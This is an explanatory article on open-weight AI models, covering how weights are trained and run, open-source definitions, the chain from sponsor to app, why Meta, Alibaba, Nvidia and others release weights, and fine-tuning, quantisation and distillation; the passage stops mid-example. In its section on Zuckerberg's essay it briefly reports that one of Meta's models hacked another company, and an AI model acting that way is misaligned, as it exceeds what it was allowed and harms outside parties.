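# Open-weight AI models: why companies release them and what that does to consumer applications

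## What is an open-weight model, and how does it reach the people who use an app?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. The companies behind the best-known chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, keep the weights of their strongest models on their own machines and sell access to those models. Alibaba, Meta, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and a group of younger Chinese companies also train models at great expense, but they publish the weights of at least some of them. OpenAI has also published the weights of two models, named gpt-oss. Other firms use these weights to build chatbots, companions, search tools, image generators and phone features, and users may never learn whose model a product runs on.

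The main place to find the files is the website Hugging Face. According to Jensen Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, it hosts more than 3 million models and has more than 18 million users.

### What the weights are, and why a copy costs so little

A language model is a very long calculation. It takes in text cut into tokens, which are units roughly the size of a short word, and combines them with a huge store of numbers called weights. It then produces a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again until the answer is complete. Running the model requires only the weights and a little code that sets the order of the operations.

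A model's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A program gives the model a passage of text, compares the token the model predicted with the token that really came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Models range in size from under 1 billion parameters to nearly 3 trillion, according to the journalist Paul Gillin (2026) in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*.

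Engineers use a rule of thumb to estimate how much computing a model requires. Reading or writing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight. Learning from one token takes about six, because the program must also work out how each weight should change. Training a model with N weights on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, while an answer of T tokens takes about 2NT. Training thus takes about as much computing as 3D/T answers, whatever the model's size. To illustrate with round figures, training on 15 trillion tokens uses about as much computing as 90 billion answers of 500 tokens each.

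The sponsor, the company that pays for training, bears that cost once, along with the cost of salaries, data and failed training runs. Anyone who downloads the model pays none of these costs.

Running a copy still takes hardware, and memory usually runs out first. Weights commonly take up two bytes each, so a model with 30 billion of them fills 60 gigabytes and a model with 3 trillion fills 6 terabytes. The larger model needs a rack of specialised processors in a data centre, so although anyone may download the largest open-weight models, few people can run them on their own equipment. A hobbyist can just about run the smaller one. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) described Meta's Muse Glimmer, which is about that size, as small enough for a Mac or a PC with one consumer graphics processor. Such processors generally have less than 60 gigabytes of memory, so home users will usually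 run a compressed copy.

### Downloading a model and renting one

A customer uses a closed model through its owner's paid API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends text over the internet and gets text back, but the customer never receives a copy of the model. The owner can log requests, refuse them, raise the price, replace the model with a newer one or close the customer's account.

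Someone who downloads a model's weights has their own copy of the file. The company that released it cannot change that copy, take it back or see what people ask the model. It also cannot repair faults in copies that have already been downloaded. Whoever downloads the weights has to find the machines and people to run them. In the developer survey behind Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the cost of infrastructure and computing was the most commonly named difficulty, cited by 27 per cent of 1,411 respondents.

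Many app makers avoid that work by renting an open-weight model from a host, a company that runs such models on its own computers and charges for their use. For the app maker, this is much like renting a closed model, but if the host raises its prices or shuts down, another host can offer the same weights, or the app maker can download them. For example, Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can rent Amazon's newest model, Ergo, through the company's hosting service, Bedrock, or download the weights from Hugging Face and run them on their own hardware.

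### Open weights and open source

Companies and newspapers often call open-weight models "open source", but not everyone accepts the label. Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence, and Davison wrote that the company was "open sourcing the model weights". Dent (2026) put the phrase in quotation marks in *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*.

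The dispute is over what a person needs to understand and rebuild a system. Source code is the text that programmers write, and anyone who has it can read how a program works and rebuild it. Weights are closer to the finished program. Someone who has them can run the model and even change its behaviour, but cannot tell from them what text it was trained on or repeat the training.

The non-profit Open Source Initiative, in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, reserves the name for a system that comes with all necessary code, data and parameters under legal terms it approves. In the full text the Open Source Initiative sets out four freedoms. People must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. For a machine-learning system these freedoms depend on access to three things:

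- **Data information:** enough detail about the training data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". This includes a complete description of all the data, where it came from, and how the developers selected, labelled and filtered it, with a list of what others can obtain and where.
- **Code:** the complete source code for preparing the data and for training and running the system.
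- **Parameters:** the weights and other settings.

Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, developers can describe training data they may not pass on, such as medical records, instead of publishing it. The Initiative's companion explanation, however, lists "all legally shareable data" among the components. In *Open Language Models* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the OLMo family of models, defines open source more simply as the weights plus the training data and code.

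The best-known releases meet neither standard. Mozilla examined sixteen notable ones in August 2026 and found that none supplied the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The presentation is a little muddled, because the ten criteria printed beside the finding come from the Initiative's older definition of open-source software, which has no requirement about training data. The finding covers only prominent models, and fully open ones do exist. Lambert names OLMo, Pythia, SmolLM and Marin, and Mozilla's chief technology officer points to a Swiss public consortium that released its weights, data and training code together. Nvidia's Nemotron models are in between, with much of their data published but not all.

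Outsiders, including an app's users, can test an open-weight model as much as they like and learn a good deal about what it does. But without information about the training data, they cannot check whether the model was trained on copyrighted novels, private messages or the answers to the tests on which it scores well. They also cannot assume they may use the files however they like, because some sponsors attach licences with conditions that the four freedoms rule out.

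### From sponsor to user

Between the company that trains a model and the person who types into an app there are up to four other parties.

| Link | Example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Alibaba, which trains the Qwen models | The training data, the habits and refusals the model learns, the licence |
| Hub | Hugging Face | Which files it lists and on what terms people can download them |
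| Adapter | Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed and ready-to-train copies | How a variant differs from the released model |
| Host | Amazon, through Bedrock | The hardware, the speed, the price, the records it keeps of requests |
| App maker | The firm behind a chat app | The choice of model, the hidden instructions, the filters, who may sign up |
| User | The person with the phone | The question, and the choice of app |

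The adapter takes a released model, called the base model, and publishes an altered version, called a derivative. It may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples to change its behaviour. It may also quantise the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller hardware. Going from sixteen bits per weight to four, for example, shrinks a 60-gigabyte model to 15 gigabytes. A related technique, distillation, trains one model on the outputs of another, usually to give a small model some of the skill of a large one.

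Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's figures from the summer of 2026, reported 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models alone, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day. By the end of November the total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn report.

Suppose a man with a cold asks a cheap chat app whether he can take ibuprofen with his cough syrup. The app is built on a fine-tuned Qwen model. His phone sends the question to the app maker's server, which adds his earlier messages and a set of instructions he never sees, perhaps telling the model to be brief and friendly and to recommend a pharmacist when in doubt. The server sends all of this to a host, either directly or through a broker such as OpenRouter, which, as Gillin explained, connects developers with hundreds of models from dozens of providers through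 a single interface. The host's processors run the text through the model's weights and produce the answer token by token. The host returns the answer to the app maker, whose software may check it against a filter before sending it to the phone.

Alibaba, Hugging Face and the adapter finished their work weeks or months earlier and never see the question, but the answer depends heavily on Alibaba and the adapter. Alibaba's choice of training data largely determined what information the model can give about ibuprofen, and its later training taught the model when to be careful. The adapter may have weakened that caution while trying to make the model chattier. If the advice is dangerous, the cause could also be a badly compressed copy at the host or a careless line in the app maker's instructions. The man with the cold deals only with the app maker and cannot tell what the cause was.

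In a closed chatbot such as ChatGPT, one company does all the work, from training to the app. Open weights let different companies do different parts, though one company can still do several. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents an open-weight model on the same site where the company offers its own Kimi app and paid interface, so a person can use Kimi without any outside host or app maker. Amazon trains Ergo, hosts it, and offers it inside its own programming tool, Kiro. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, where it has put more than 500 models, for about $12.9 billion. Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it.

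The chain can also be shorter at the user's end. Someone who runs Muse Glimmer on a home computer is both user and host. With a suitable program installed, they can ask it a question about cough syrup without the question leaving that computer.

### Releases by date

Open-weight models are now fairly close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and Ergo first among the American ones. Publicly available closed models had reached the same scores 93 and 177 days earlier, respectively. The months given below, up to GLM-5.3, come from Lambert's timeline.

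- **February 2023:** LLaMA, from Meta.
- **July 2023:** Llama 2, from Meta.
- **September 2023:** Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral AI. The "7B" stands for 7 billion parameters.
- **July 2024:** Llama 3.1, from Meta, with up to 405 billion parameters.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.
- **April 2025:** Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba.
- **August 2025:** gpt-oss, from OpenAI.
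- **July 2026:** Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.
- **August 2026:** GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu; Muse Glimmer, from Meta; and Qwen3.8-27B, from Alibaba.
- **October 2026:** Mistral Large 4, a model with 1 trillion parameters, whose release Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported on the 29th.
- **November 2026:** Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI, which put the weights on Hugging Face on the 4th.
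- **December 2026:** Ergo, which Amazon (2026) announced on the 1st.

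## Why do companies pay to train models and then give the weights away?

A company that releases an open-weight model pays the whole cost of training and earns nothing when someone else runs a downloaded copy. It can keep releasing models this way only if they bring in money elsewhere, or if its owners believe they eventually will. Meta earns that money from advertising, Alibaba from cloud computing, and Nvidia from chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had to become known before they could sell much abroad. OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, release smaller open-weight models for customers who would not or could not buy the main product.

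### Making a complement cheap

Two goods are complements when people use them together, as with printers and ink, so a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. A company that sells one therefore gains when the other gets cheaper, and may pay to lower its price.

Suppose 1,000 small shops are each considering an AI-made advert on a social network, which charges $20 for the space. The extra profit each shop expects from the advert, before paying for it, is spread evenly from $20 to $30. If the only good model belongs to a company that charges $5 per advert, the total cost is $25 and 500 shops advertise. The network takes $10,000 and the model's owner takes $2,500. Now suppose the network trains a similar model and releases the weights, and competing hosts push the price of using it down to $1. The total cost falls to $21, 900 shops advertise, and the network takes $18,000. The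 network earns nothing from the model itself, but it would still gain overall if training cost less than $8,000.

The usual example is Meta, which gets nearly all its income from advertising. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why in a 2024 essay about Llama, the open-weight models Meta was then releasing. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*, he wrote that Meta must avoid "a competitor's closed ecosystem where they can restrict what we build". He also argued that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing Llama did not undercut its revenue.

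Meta trains its own model because it fears depending on a competitor, but it could do that and keep the weights private. Publishing them makes it harder for rivals to charge high prices. It also leads outside programmers to write software that makes the model faster and easier to use, and Meta can use that software itself. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, calls this motive "strategic market openness" and compares the practice to outsourcing, because a large developer leaves part of the work to companies further down the chain and may keep some control over how they do it.

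It is hard to say how much advertising Meta has gained by releasing its weights. A shop that makes an advert with Meta's own tools uses whatever model Meta has put in them, and Meta can offer those tools cheaply without releasing any weights. The complement argument applies best to outside apps that bring people or advertisers to Facebook and Instagram, a much narrower category than AI as a whole.

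### Meta's changes of course

Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023 and, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, made Llama weights widely available through 2025. But by that summer, Zuckerberg was writing about "superintelligence", AI that surpasses human ability, and warning that its risks might limit what Meta could open-source, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*.

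Meta did not release the weights of its next big model, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark* (8 April 2026) and offered through its own apps and an API. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described a clean break with Llama, which had met a middling reception. It also reported Zuckerberg's promise that the Muse family would include new open models. In July Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 together with the Meta Model API, which *Meta Sparks A Price War* called the company's first paid access to its models. Because Meta now sold access, Zuckerberg could no longer say that releasing a model's weights cost the company no revenue.

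Meta changed course again in August. According to Patience's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026), the company launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model, then promised five days later, on 10 August, to publish its weights. On the same day it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the Muse Spark 1.2 weights would follow "in the next few weeks".

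The weights followed nine weeks later. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release on 15 October, and the headline of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this was the promised model under a new name. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Muse Glimmer came with a standard open-source licence, but Meta wrote its own licence for Muse Spark Open, with "limited commercial terms" under which many developers pay nothing.

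Three days earlier, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had introduced two models that the company called its most capable yet. Meta offered them only through its API and its programming tool, Muse Code, and did not release the weights. Muse Spark 1.3 was also out by then. Meta kept its promise, but the model was no longer its best.

Some newspaper accounts of these events are wrong. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* says that Muse Spark first appeared in July, but Meta's own announcement is dated April. The mistake may have arisen because Meta began charging for access in July. The article also says that Muse Spark would remain closed, which the October release contradicts. It describes Muse Glimmer as nearly identical to Muse Spark, but Muse Glimmer has less than a twenty-seventh as many parameters as Muse Spark Open.

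Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words, with the August release. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that it came days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. Zuckerberg argues that safety depends on a balance of power and that people should not have to trust a few institutions with superintelligence. He also describes how Meta might make money by giving billions of people a free version and auctioning additional computing to those who want it.

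Zuckerberg aimed part of the essay at Washington. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported his complaint that American restrictions help foreign labs. In a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, he wrote that the United States and its allies should lead in open-source AI. Meta therefore has a political reason to release weights, since a good American open model helps it persuade lawmakers to leave such models alone. Patience also sees a commercial reason, and calls Meta's open models "a distribution strategy for hardware the company does not control". Meta makes no laptops, but Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on those made by other companies.

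Zuckerberg may well believe all of this, but the argument about concentrated power applies most strongly to the most capable models, which Meta kept closed in October.

### Renting computers and selling chips

Alibaba has a more direct way to earn from its Qwen models. It runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, and app makers who build on Qwen usually need someone to host the model. Xu and colleagues note that Alibaba charges for hosting Qwen through its Cloud Model Studio, and that IBM does the same for its Granite models through its own service. Amazon now has a similar arrangement with Ergo and Bedrock.

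Other hosts can offer the same weights and have no training costs to recover. If Alibaba served only a fifth of all paid Qwen use, a release would have to increase that use more than fivefold for Alibaba to serve more than it would have with a closed model. In practice, Alibaba can earn more from a release with a smaller increase, since a company that comes for Qwen may also rent storage and databases. Competition from other hosts still helps explain why Alibaba does not release every model. When it launched Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, in September 2025, it sold access and kept the weights.

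Nvidia has less to fear from rival hosts because it sells chips to most of them. A good free model gives thousands of companies a reason to run AI on their own machines, many of which will contain Nvidia chips. Nvidia also benefits from having many customers. If a few closed labs did nearly all the computing, they could bargain hard over prices or design their own chips, as Google and Amazon already do. Nvidia can therefore treat its Nemotron models, and much of its planned purchase of Hugging Face, as a cost of selling hardware. It loses few sales from Huang's promise that Hugging Face users will not need Nvidia chips, as long as so many of them buy those chips anyway.

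Most AI software was written with Nvidia's chips in mind, and buyers worry that it will run badly on anything else, including chips from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor. In 2025 AMD released Instella, a family of small language models trained on its own MI300X processors, which showed that the chips could be used to train language models. Other companies' open weights also help AMD, because anyone can adapt them to its hardware and publish the result. Meta released Muse Spark Open with code tuned for Nvidia and AMD chips, and the tuning made the whole model 3 per cent faster on AMD's MI350.

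Companies with these interests have also lobbied together. On 24 July 2026, a group including model developers, cloud firms and hardware makers published an open letter defending open weights, hosted by Microsoft (2026). The signatories warned against "premature restrictions on open models" and defended distillation as a widely used technique, though they accepted that unlawful copying from closed models was a real concern. They are right that open weights help customers avoid dependence on one supplier, but many of them also sell the products or services those customers would need instead.

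### Becoming known, and serving customers who cannot use a closed model

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had no large cloud or advertising business for open weights to support. A foreign company had little reason to pay an unknown Chinese lab for access to a closed model, and might have been unwilling to send it private data. Open weights remove much of both obstacles because the company can test the model and run it on its own computers. The lab loses little revenue, since few of these companies would have paid for access anyway.

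DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a similar explanation in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He said a closed model offers only a temporary lead, the company's real strength is its team, and publishing earns respect and attracts talented people. DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1 later appeared in *Nature*, an unusual place for a company to describe a product. Moonshot gained attention in July 2026 when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third on its index of model intelligence. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi and has its own app, so some people who hear of the model through the free weights become paying customers.

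OpenAI was already famous when it released gpt-oss in August 2025, and it kept its flagship models closed. It presented the open models in its announcement as an addition to the ones it sells, useful to organisations that lack the budget or flexibility for a proprietary service. These include hospitals that are not allowed to send records to an outside company and firms that need AI on ships with poor internet connections. Without gpt-oss they would use Qwen or Llama, so OpenAI loses few sales by giving it to them free.

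Google does much the same with Gemma, a family of small models that run on phones and laptops, while it sells access to the larger Gemini. Both companies have to keep the free model weaker than the paid one. If gpt-oss were as good as OpenAI's best model, customers who now pay OpenAI could rent gpt-oss from a cheaper host.

### How open should a developer be?

Openness wins customers, but it can also make it easier for them to leave. Xu and colleagues study this trade-off in a mathematical model, revised in November 2026, of a developer that sells the use of its own AI model, as Alibaba does with Qwen. They treat openness as a scale from zero to some maximum, and include documentation, tools, and permission to adapt the AI model as well as its weights.

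In the first of two periods, the developer chooses a fee *w* for each unit of use and a degree of openness *η*. An app maker then decides how much effort *Q* to put into adapting the model. People use a better app more, so *Q* also stands for the app's quality and the amount of use. In the second period, a rival developer arrives with an equally good model at a low fee, and the app maker chooses between the two developers.

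The app maker earns *θ* per unit of use, and adapting the model costs *cQ*²/(1 + *η*), so greater openness makes the work cheaper. Its profit in the first period is

(*θ* − *w*)*Q* − *cQ*²/(1 + *η*),

which is highest when *Q* = (1 + *η*)(*θ* − *w*)/2*c*. A lower fee or greater openness therefore leads to a better app.

In the second period, the app maker either stays with the first model or switches to the rival's. The tools and information the first developer published also help the app maker adapt the rival's model, and divide the cost of doing so by 1 + *η*. The app maker's experience with the first model helps only with that model, and divides the cost of staying by 1 + *kQ*, where *k* measures how strongly experience builds up. Both developers are fully open by then and charge the same low fee, so the app maker stays if *kQ* is at least as large as *η*.

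In one of their illustrations, Xu and colleagues use *θ* = 5, *c* = 1, a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5. If *k* is 0.2 and a fully open developer charges the high fee, *Q* is 2.5 × 2.5/2 = 3.125. Experience is worth 0.2 × 3.125 = 0.625, well below 1.5, so the app maker leaves. The developer earns 2.5 × 3.125 = 7.81 in the first period and nothing in the second. Xu and colleagues call this strategy Harvest.

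The developer could instead keep the high fee and reduce openness to 0.33, a strategy called Defend. The app maker puts in less effort, and *Q* falls to 1.67. Experience is now worth 0.2 × 1.67 = 0.33, just enough to make the app maker stay. The developer earns 4.17 in the first period and 3.75 in the second, or 7.92 in total, slightly more than before.

Under Dominate, the developer charges the low fee from the start. The app maker does more with the model and learns more, so the developer can be fairly open without losing it. At *k* = 0.2 this brings in only 7.16. It becomes the best choice when learning is stronger, as the same calculation shows for other values of *k*:

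| Strength of learning (*k*) | Income from Harvest | Income from Defend | Income from Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.23 | 7.81 | 8.33 | 8.16 | 0.40 |
| 0.26 | 7.81 | 8.80 | 9.49 | 1.41 |

When learning is weak, the developer cannot profitably keep the app maker, so it may as well be open and charge what it can. Once *k* passes about 0.19, the app maker is worth keeping, and the developer becomes much less open. As learning grows stronger still, experience does more to keep the app maker, so the developer can open up again.

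Suppose a law requires full openness, and *k* is 0.26. Without the law, the developer would choose Dominate, with a low fee and openness of 1.41. With the law, the developer cannot keep the app maker even at the low fee, because *kQ* reaches only 1.46, below the required openness of 1.5. The developer therefore gives up on keeping the app maker for the second period and charges the high fee in the first. The app maker's first-period effort drops from 5.42 to 3.125, even though the model is more open.

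Xu and colleagues measure welfare as the profits of all three companies plus the benefit to users. The law reduces this total from 29.6 to 16.6 in the first period and raises it from 129.1 to 137.5 in the second, when the app maker moves to a rival model that is now cheaper to adapt. Welfare over the two periods falls by about 3 per cent, a result they call an openness trap.

With these values, the law does harm only when *k* lies between about 0.257 and 0.267, a narrow band at the top of the range the analysis covers. The loss is at most about 9 per cent. At *k* = 0.2, where the developer would otherwise choose Defend, the same law raises welfare from 56 to 154. The numbers are invented, so a government cannot base policy on them, but they give little support to a general case against requiring openness.

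The trap also depends on some strong assumptions. What the app maker learns must be useless with the rival's model. When Xu and colleagues let part of that learning carry over, the trap can disappear, and in practice a good set of tests or a well-organised collection of customer questions is useful with any model. The published material must also help the rival a great deal. In their example, the trap disappears if that effect is weak enough. Finally, the app maker must choose with only its current profit in mind.

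The assumption about the fee fits open-weight models least well. In this economic model, a fully open developer can still charge 2.5 because it alone sells the use of its AI model. Once the weights are released under a permissive licence, other hosts can offer the same AI model for less, and Harvest might then bring in very little. A licence that restricts commercial hosting would protect the fee, so Meta's choice of such terms for Muse Spark Open makes sense.

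Xu and colleagues also consider a developer that owns the app. Such a company chooses full openness, since its own app cannot switch to a rival's model. Meta was in a similar position in the Llama years, when it was its own main customer. Users do not always benefit. At *k* = 0.1, the combined company puts twice as much effort into the app as an independent app maker would in the first period, but less in the second, when it is tied to its own model and the independent maker would have used the rival's. In some cases, the developer responds to a government subsidy for using AI by raising its fee by more than the subsidy and becoming less open.

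### If a sponsor had the best model in the world

Xu and colleagues assume that the two models are equally good, so their analysis cannot show what a sponsor would do with a model clearly better than the rest. Actual releases do not show this either, because even the strongest open-weight model in Raschka's ranking trailed the closed ones.

Nvidia would probably still have a reason to release its model's weights if that model were the best in the world. The model would create a great deal of demand for chips, and more if anyone could run it. But Nvidia would have to consider the closed labs, which are among its largest customers and would lose business to a better free model.

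The complement argument is weaker than it looks. The network in the advertising example gains because the model is cheap, but a closed model can be cheap too. A company with the best model could offer it to advertisers for $1 and charge law firms and programmers far more. If it released the weights, it would lose the income from law firms and programmers. Meta had little such income to lose when Llama trailed its competitors, but it has more now that it sells access to Muse Wonder.

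Alibaba would be similarly tempted to keep a model closed, because customers who could find it nowhere else would come to its cloud. A young lab that releases weights to become known would no longer need to once it succeeded. Liang has said that DeepSeek would stay open, and he may mean it, but his company has not yet had to turn down the money it could earn by closing the best model available. OpenAI and Google already keep the weights of their strongest models private.

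Foster expects openness to last because companies and countries are competing for leadership in AI. That seems right for the field as a whole, since some competitor behind the leader will usually have a reason to release weights. An app maker that depends on one company's open models is less secure. App makers that had built on Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, waited sixteen months for Meta's next general-purpose open model.

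## How does one released model become thousands of variants and a consumer product?

App makers that had built on Llama 4 could change the model they had, even though they could not make Meta release a successor. Anyone with a model's weights can train it further, shrink it, combine it with a related model or convert it for different hardware. They can also publish the result if the licence allows. These changes cost very little compared with the original training, so one release can lead to thousands of derivatives.

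### Fine-tuning with a small adapter

Fine-tuning uses the same procedure as the original training, but the examples are a few thousand conversations of the kind the app maker wants. The main obstacle is memory, because for every weight it adjusts, the usual method also stores the latest correction and running averages of earlier ones. This takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights, which is eight times what the model needs to run.

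Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns turns one list of 4,096 numbers into another. LoRA replaces it with

*W* + *BA*,

where *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Their product is the same size as *W*, so the two can be added. But *W* holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, while *A* and *B* together hold 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072, or 0.78 per cent as many.

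The number 16 is the adapter's rank. *A* condenses the 4,096 incoming numbers into 16, and *B* expands those 16 back to 4,096. This limits how much the adapter can change the model. A rank of 16 is usually enough to teach a tone, a format or a narrow task, but it is less suited to teaching a large body of new knowledge. *B* starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes *B*.

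After training, the developer can permanently add *BA* to *W*, which leaves the model as fast as it was before, or keep the adapter as a separate file. For a model with 8 billion weights, a rank-16 adapter covering all the large matrices takes up about 80 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model itself. A host can therefore keep one copy of the base model in memory and apply a different adapter for each customer. A company that offers fifty chat characters needs only one copy of the base model and fifty adapters.

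After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, hobbyists adopted the method for pictures and built libraries of adapters for different artistic styles. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, traced the effect in Hugging Face's records of 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Among the most popular models, the share of downloads going to models published by companies fell from 69 per cent up to 2022 to 37 per cent in 2025, while the share going to models published by individual users rose from 17 to 39 per cent.

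### Fitting a model onto smaller hardware

Quantising a model with 8 billion weights from 16 bits to 4 shrinks it from 16 gigabytes to 4.

Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so a program has to round each weight. A common method splits the weights into blocks of 32. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.7. The program stores a step size of 0.1 for the block and records each weight as a whole number of steps between −7 and 7. A weight of 0.234 becomes 2 steps, which the program later reads back as 0.2. If the block contained a weight of 7.0, the step would have to be 1.0, and 0.234 would round to zero. Small blocks limit how many weights lose precision because of one unusually large weight. The step sizes take up space too, typically half a bit per weight, so the file is about 4.5 gigabytes rather than 4.

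The table leaves out that extra half bit.

| Number of weights | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits | Where the 4-bit copy fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 0.5 GB | Most recent phones |
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB | A phone with plenty of memory |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop, or a few expensive phones |
| 27 billion (Qwen3.8-27B) | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | A laptop with 24 GB or more |
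| 816 billion (Muse Spark Open) | 1,632 GB | 408 GB | A server with several processors |

The device also needs memory for its other tasks and for the conversation, which takes about a gigabyte for every 8,000 tokens in a typical 8-billion-parameter model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) has described running Qwen3.8-27B on a laptop. Muse Spark Open is much harder to shrink enough to run on one, even though it uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion weights for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, reduces computation, but the server must keep all the weights readily available because different tokens use different ones.

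Rounding makes a model slightly worse. Each step of the calculation adds up thousands of products, and many of the small errors cancel out. At 8 bits, users rarely notice. At 4 bits, the model usually makes somewhat more mistakes, especially in long calculations and in languages that were rare in its training data. Below that, quality tends to fall quickly unless the developer trains the model to work with coarse weights. Even so, the *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) lists a 1-bit model with 27 billion weights that fits in 3.9 gigabytes and produces about 44 tokens a second on a laptop.

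The file also has to suit the software that will run it. Companies usually publish weights in a format meant for data-centre processors. Many home users need GGUF, which packs the weights, vocabulary and settings into one file. It is the format used by llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. Owners of Apple machines often use another format, MLX. People who convert a model usually quantise it at the same time. A faulty conversion can damage the model, for instance by changing the hidden markers that show where the user's message ends.

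Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that convert and repackage models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22 per cent of recent downloads. Some sponsors now convert their own models. Tencent published official GGUF copies of Hy3, a model with 299 billion weights, within eleven days of releasing it.

### Training on another model's answers, and averaging two models

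The simplest way to distil a model is to collect its answers to many thousands of questions and fine-tune another model on them. In January 2025 DeepSeek used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on them. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). Alibaba's training of the original Qwen model and DeepSeek's examples both shaped how it behaves.

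A developer who has the teacher's weights can also train the student to copy its probabilities. Suppose a recipe begins "Fry the onions until they are". An ordinary training example shows only that the next word was "soft". The teacher might give "soft" a probability of 50 per cent, "golden" 30 per cent and "translucent" 15 per cent, so the student learns from one sentence that all three are reasonable. The training program adjusts the student to reduce

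Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the teacher's probability for a token, *q* is the student's, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The total is zero when the two models agree exactly. Companies with closed models rarely reveal the full list of probabilities, so outsiders mostly have to train on written answers, and some closed labs object to that as well.

Merging needs no training at all. Suppose one developer has fine-tuned a base model *W* to write recipes, producing *W*₁, and another has fine-tuned it to speak Welsh, producing *W*₂. A third person can combine the two changes:

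*W* + *a*(*W*₁ − *W*) + *b*(*W*₂ − *W*).

The numbers *a* and *b* set how much of each change to keep. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in the recipe model and 0.47 in the Welsh one, setting *a* and *b* to 0.5 gives a merged weight of 0.515. The merged model may then write recipes in Welsh, but the two changes can also interfere with each other, and the only way to find out is to test the result. The method generally requires models with a common ancestor, because a weight in one model has no counterpart in an unrelated one.

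Merging appeals more to hobbyists than to the wider public. In the sample of popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined closely, merged models' share of downloads fell from 3.8 per cent in 2023 to 1.3 per cent in 2025, while quantised models' share rose from 1.1 to 12.2 per cent.

### One app, from download to launch

Suppose two people want to make an app that suggests dinners. Users enter any allergies and what is in the fridge, and the app replies with a short recipe. The pair choose Qwen3-8B, which has a permissive licence, and download its 16 gigabytes for free.

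They first try the model as it is, with a page of instructions. The recipes are sensible but too long, and they often call for ingredients the user does not have, so the pair decide to fine-tune. They put together 5,000 requests and have a larger model draft the answers, at about 400 tokens each. 凤凰网 gives list prices per million output tokens of $4.40 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $50 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5, so the 2 million tokens of drafts would cost about $9 with GLM-5.2 and $100 with Claude Fable 5.

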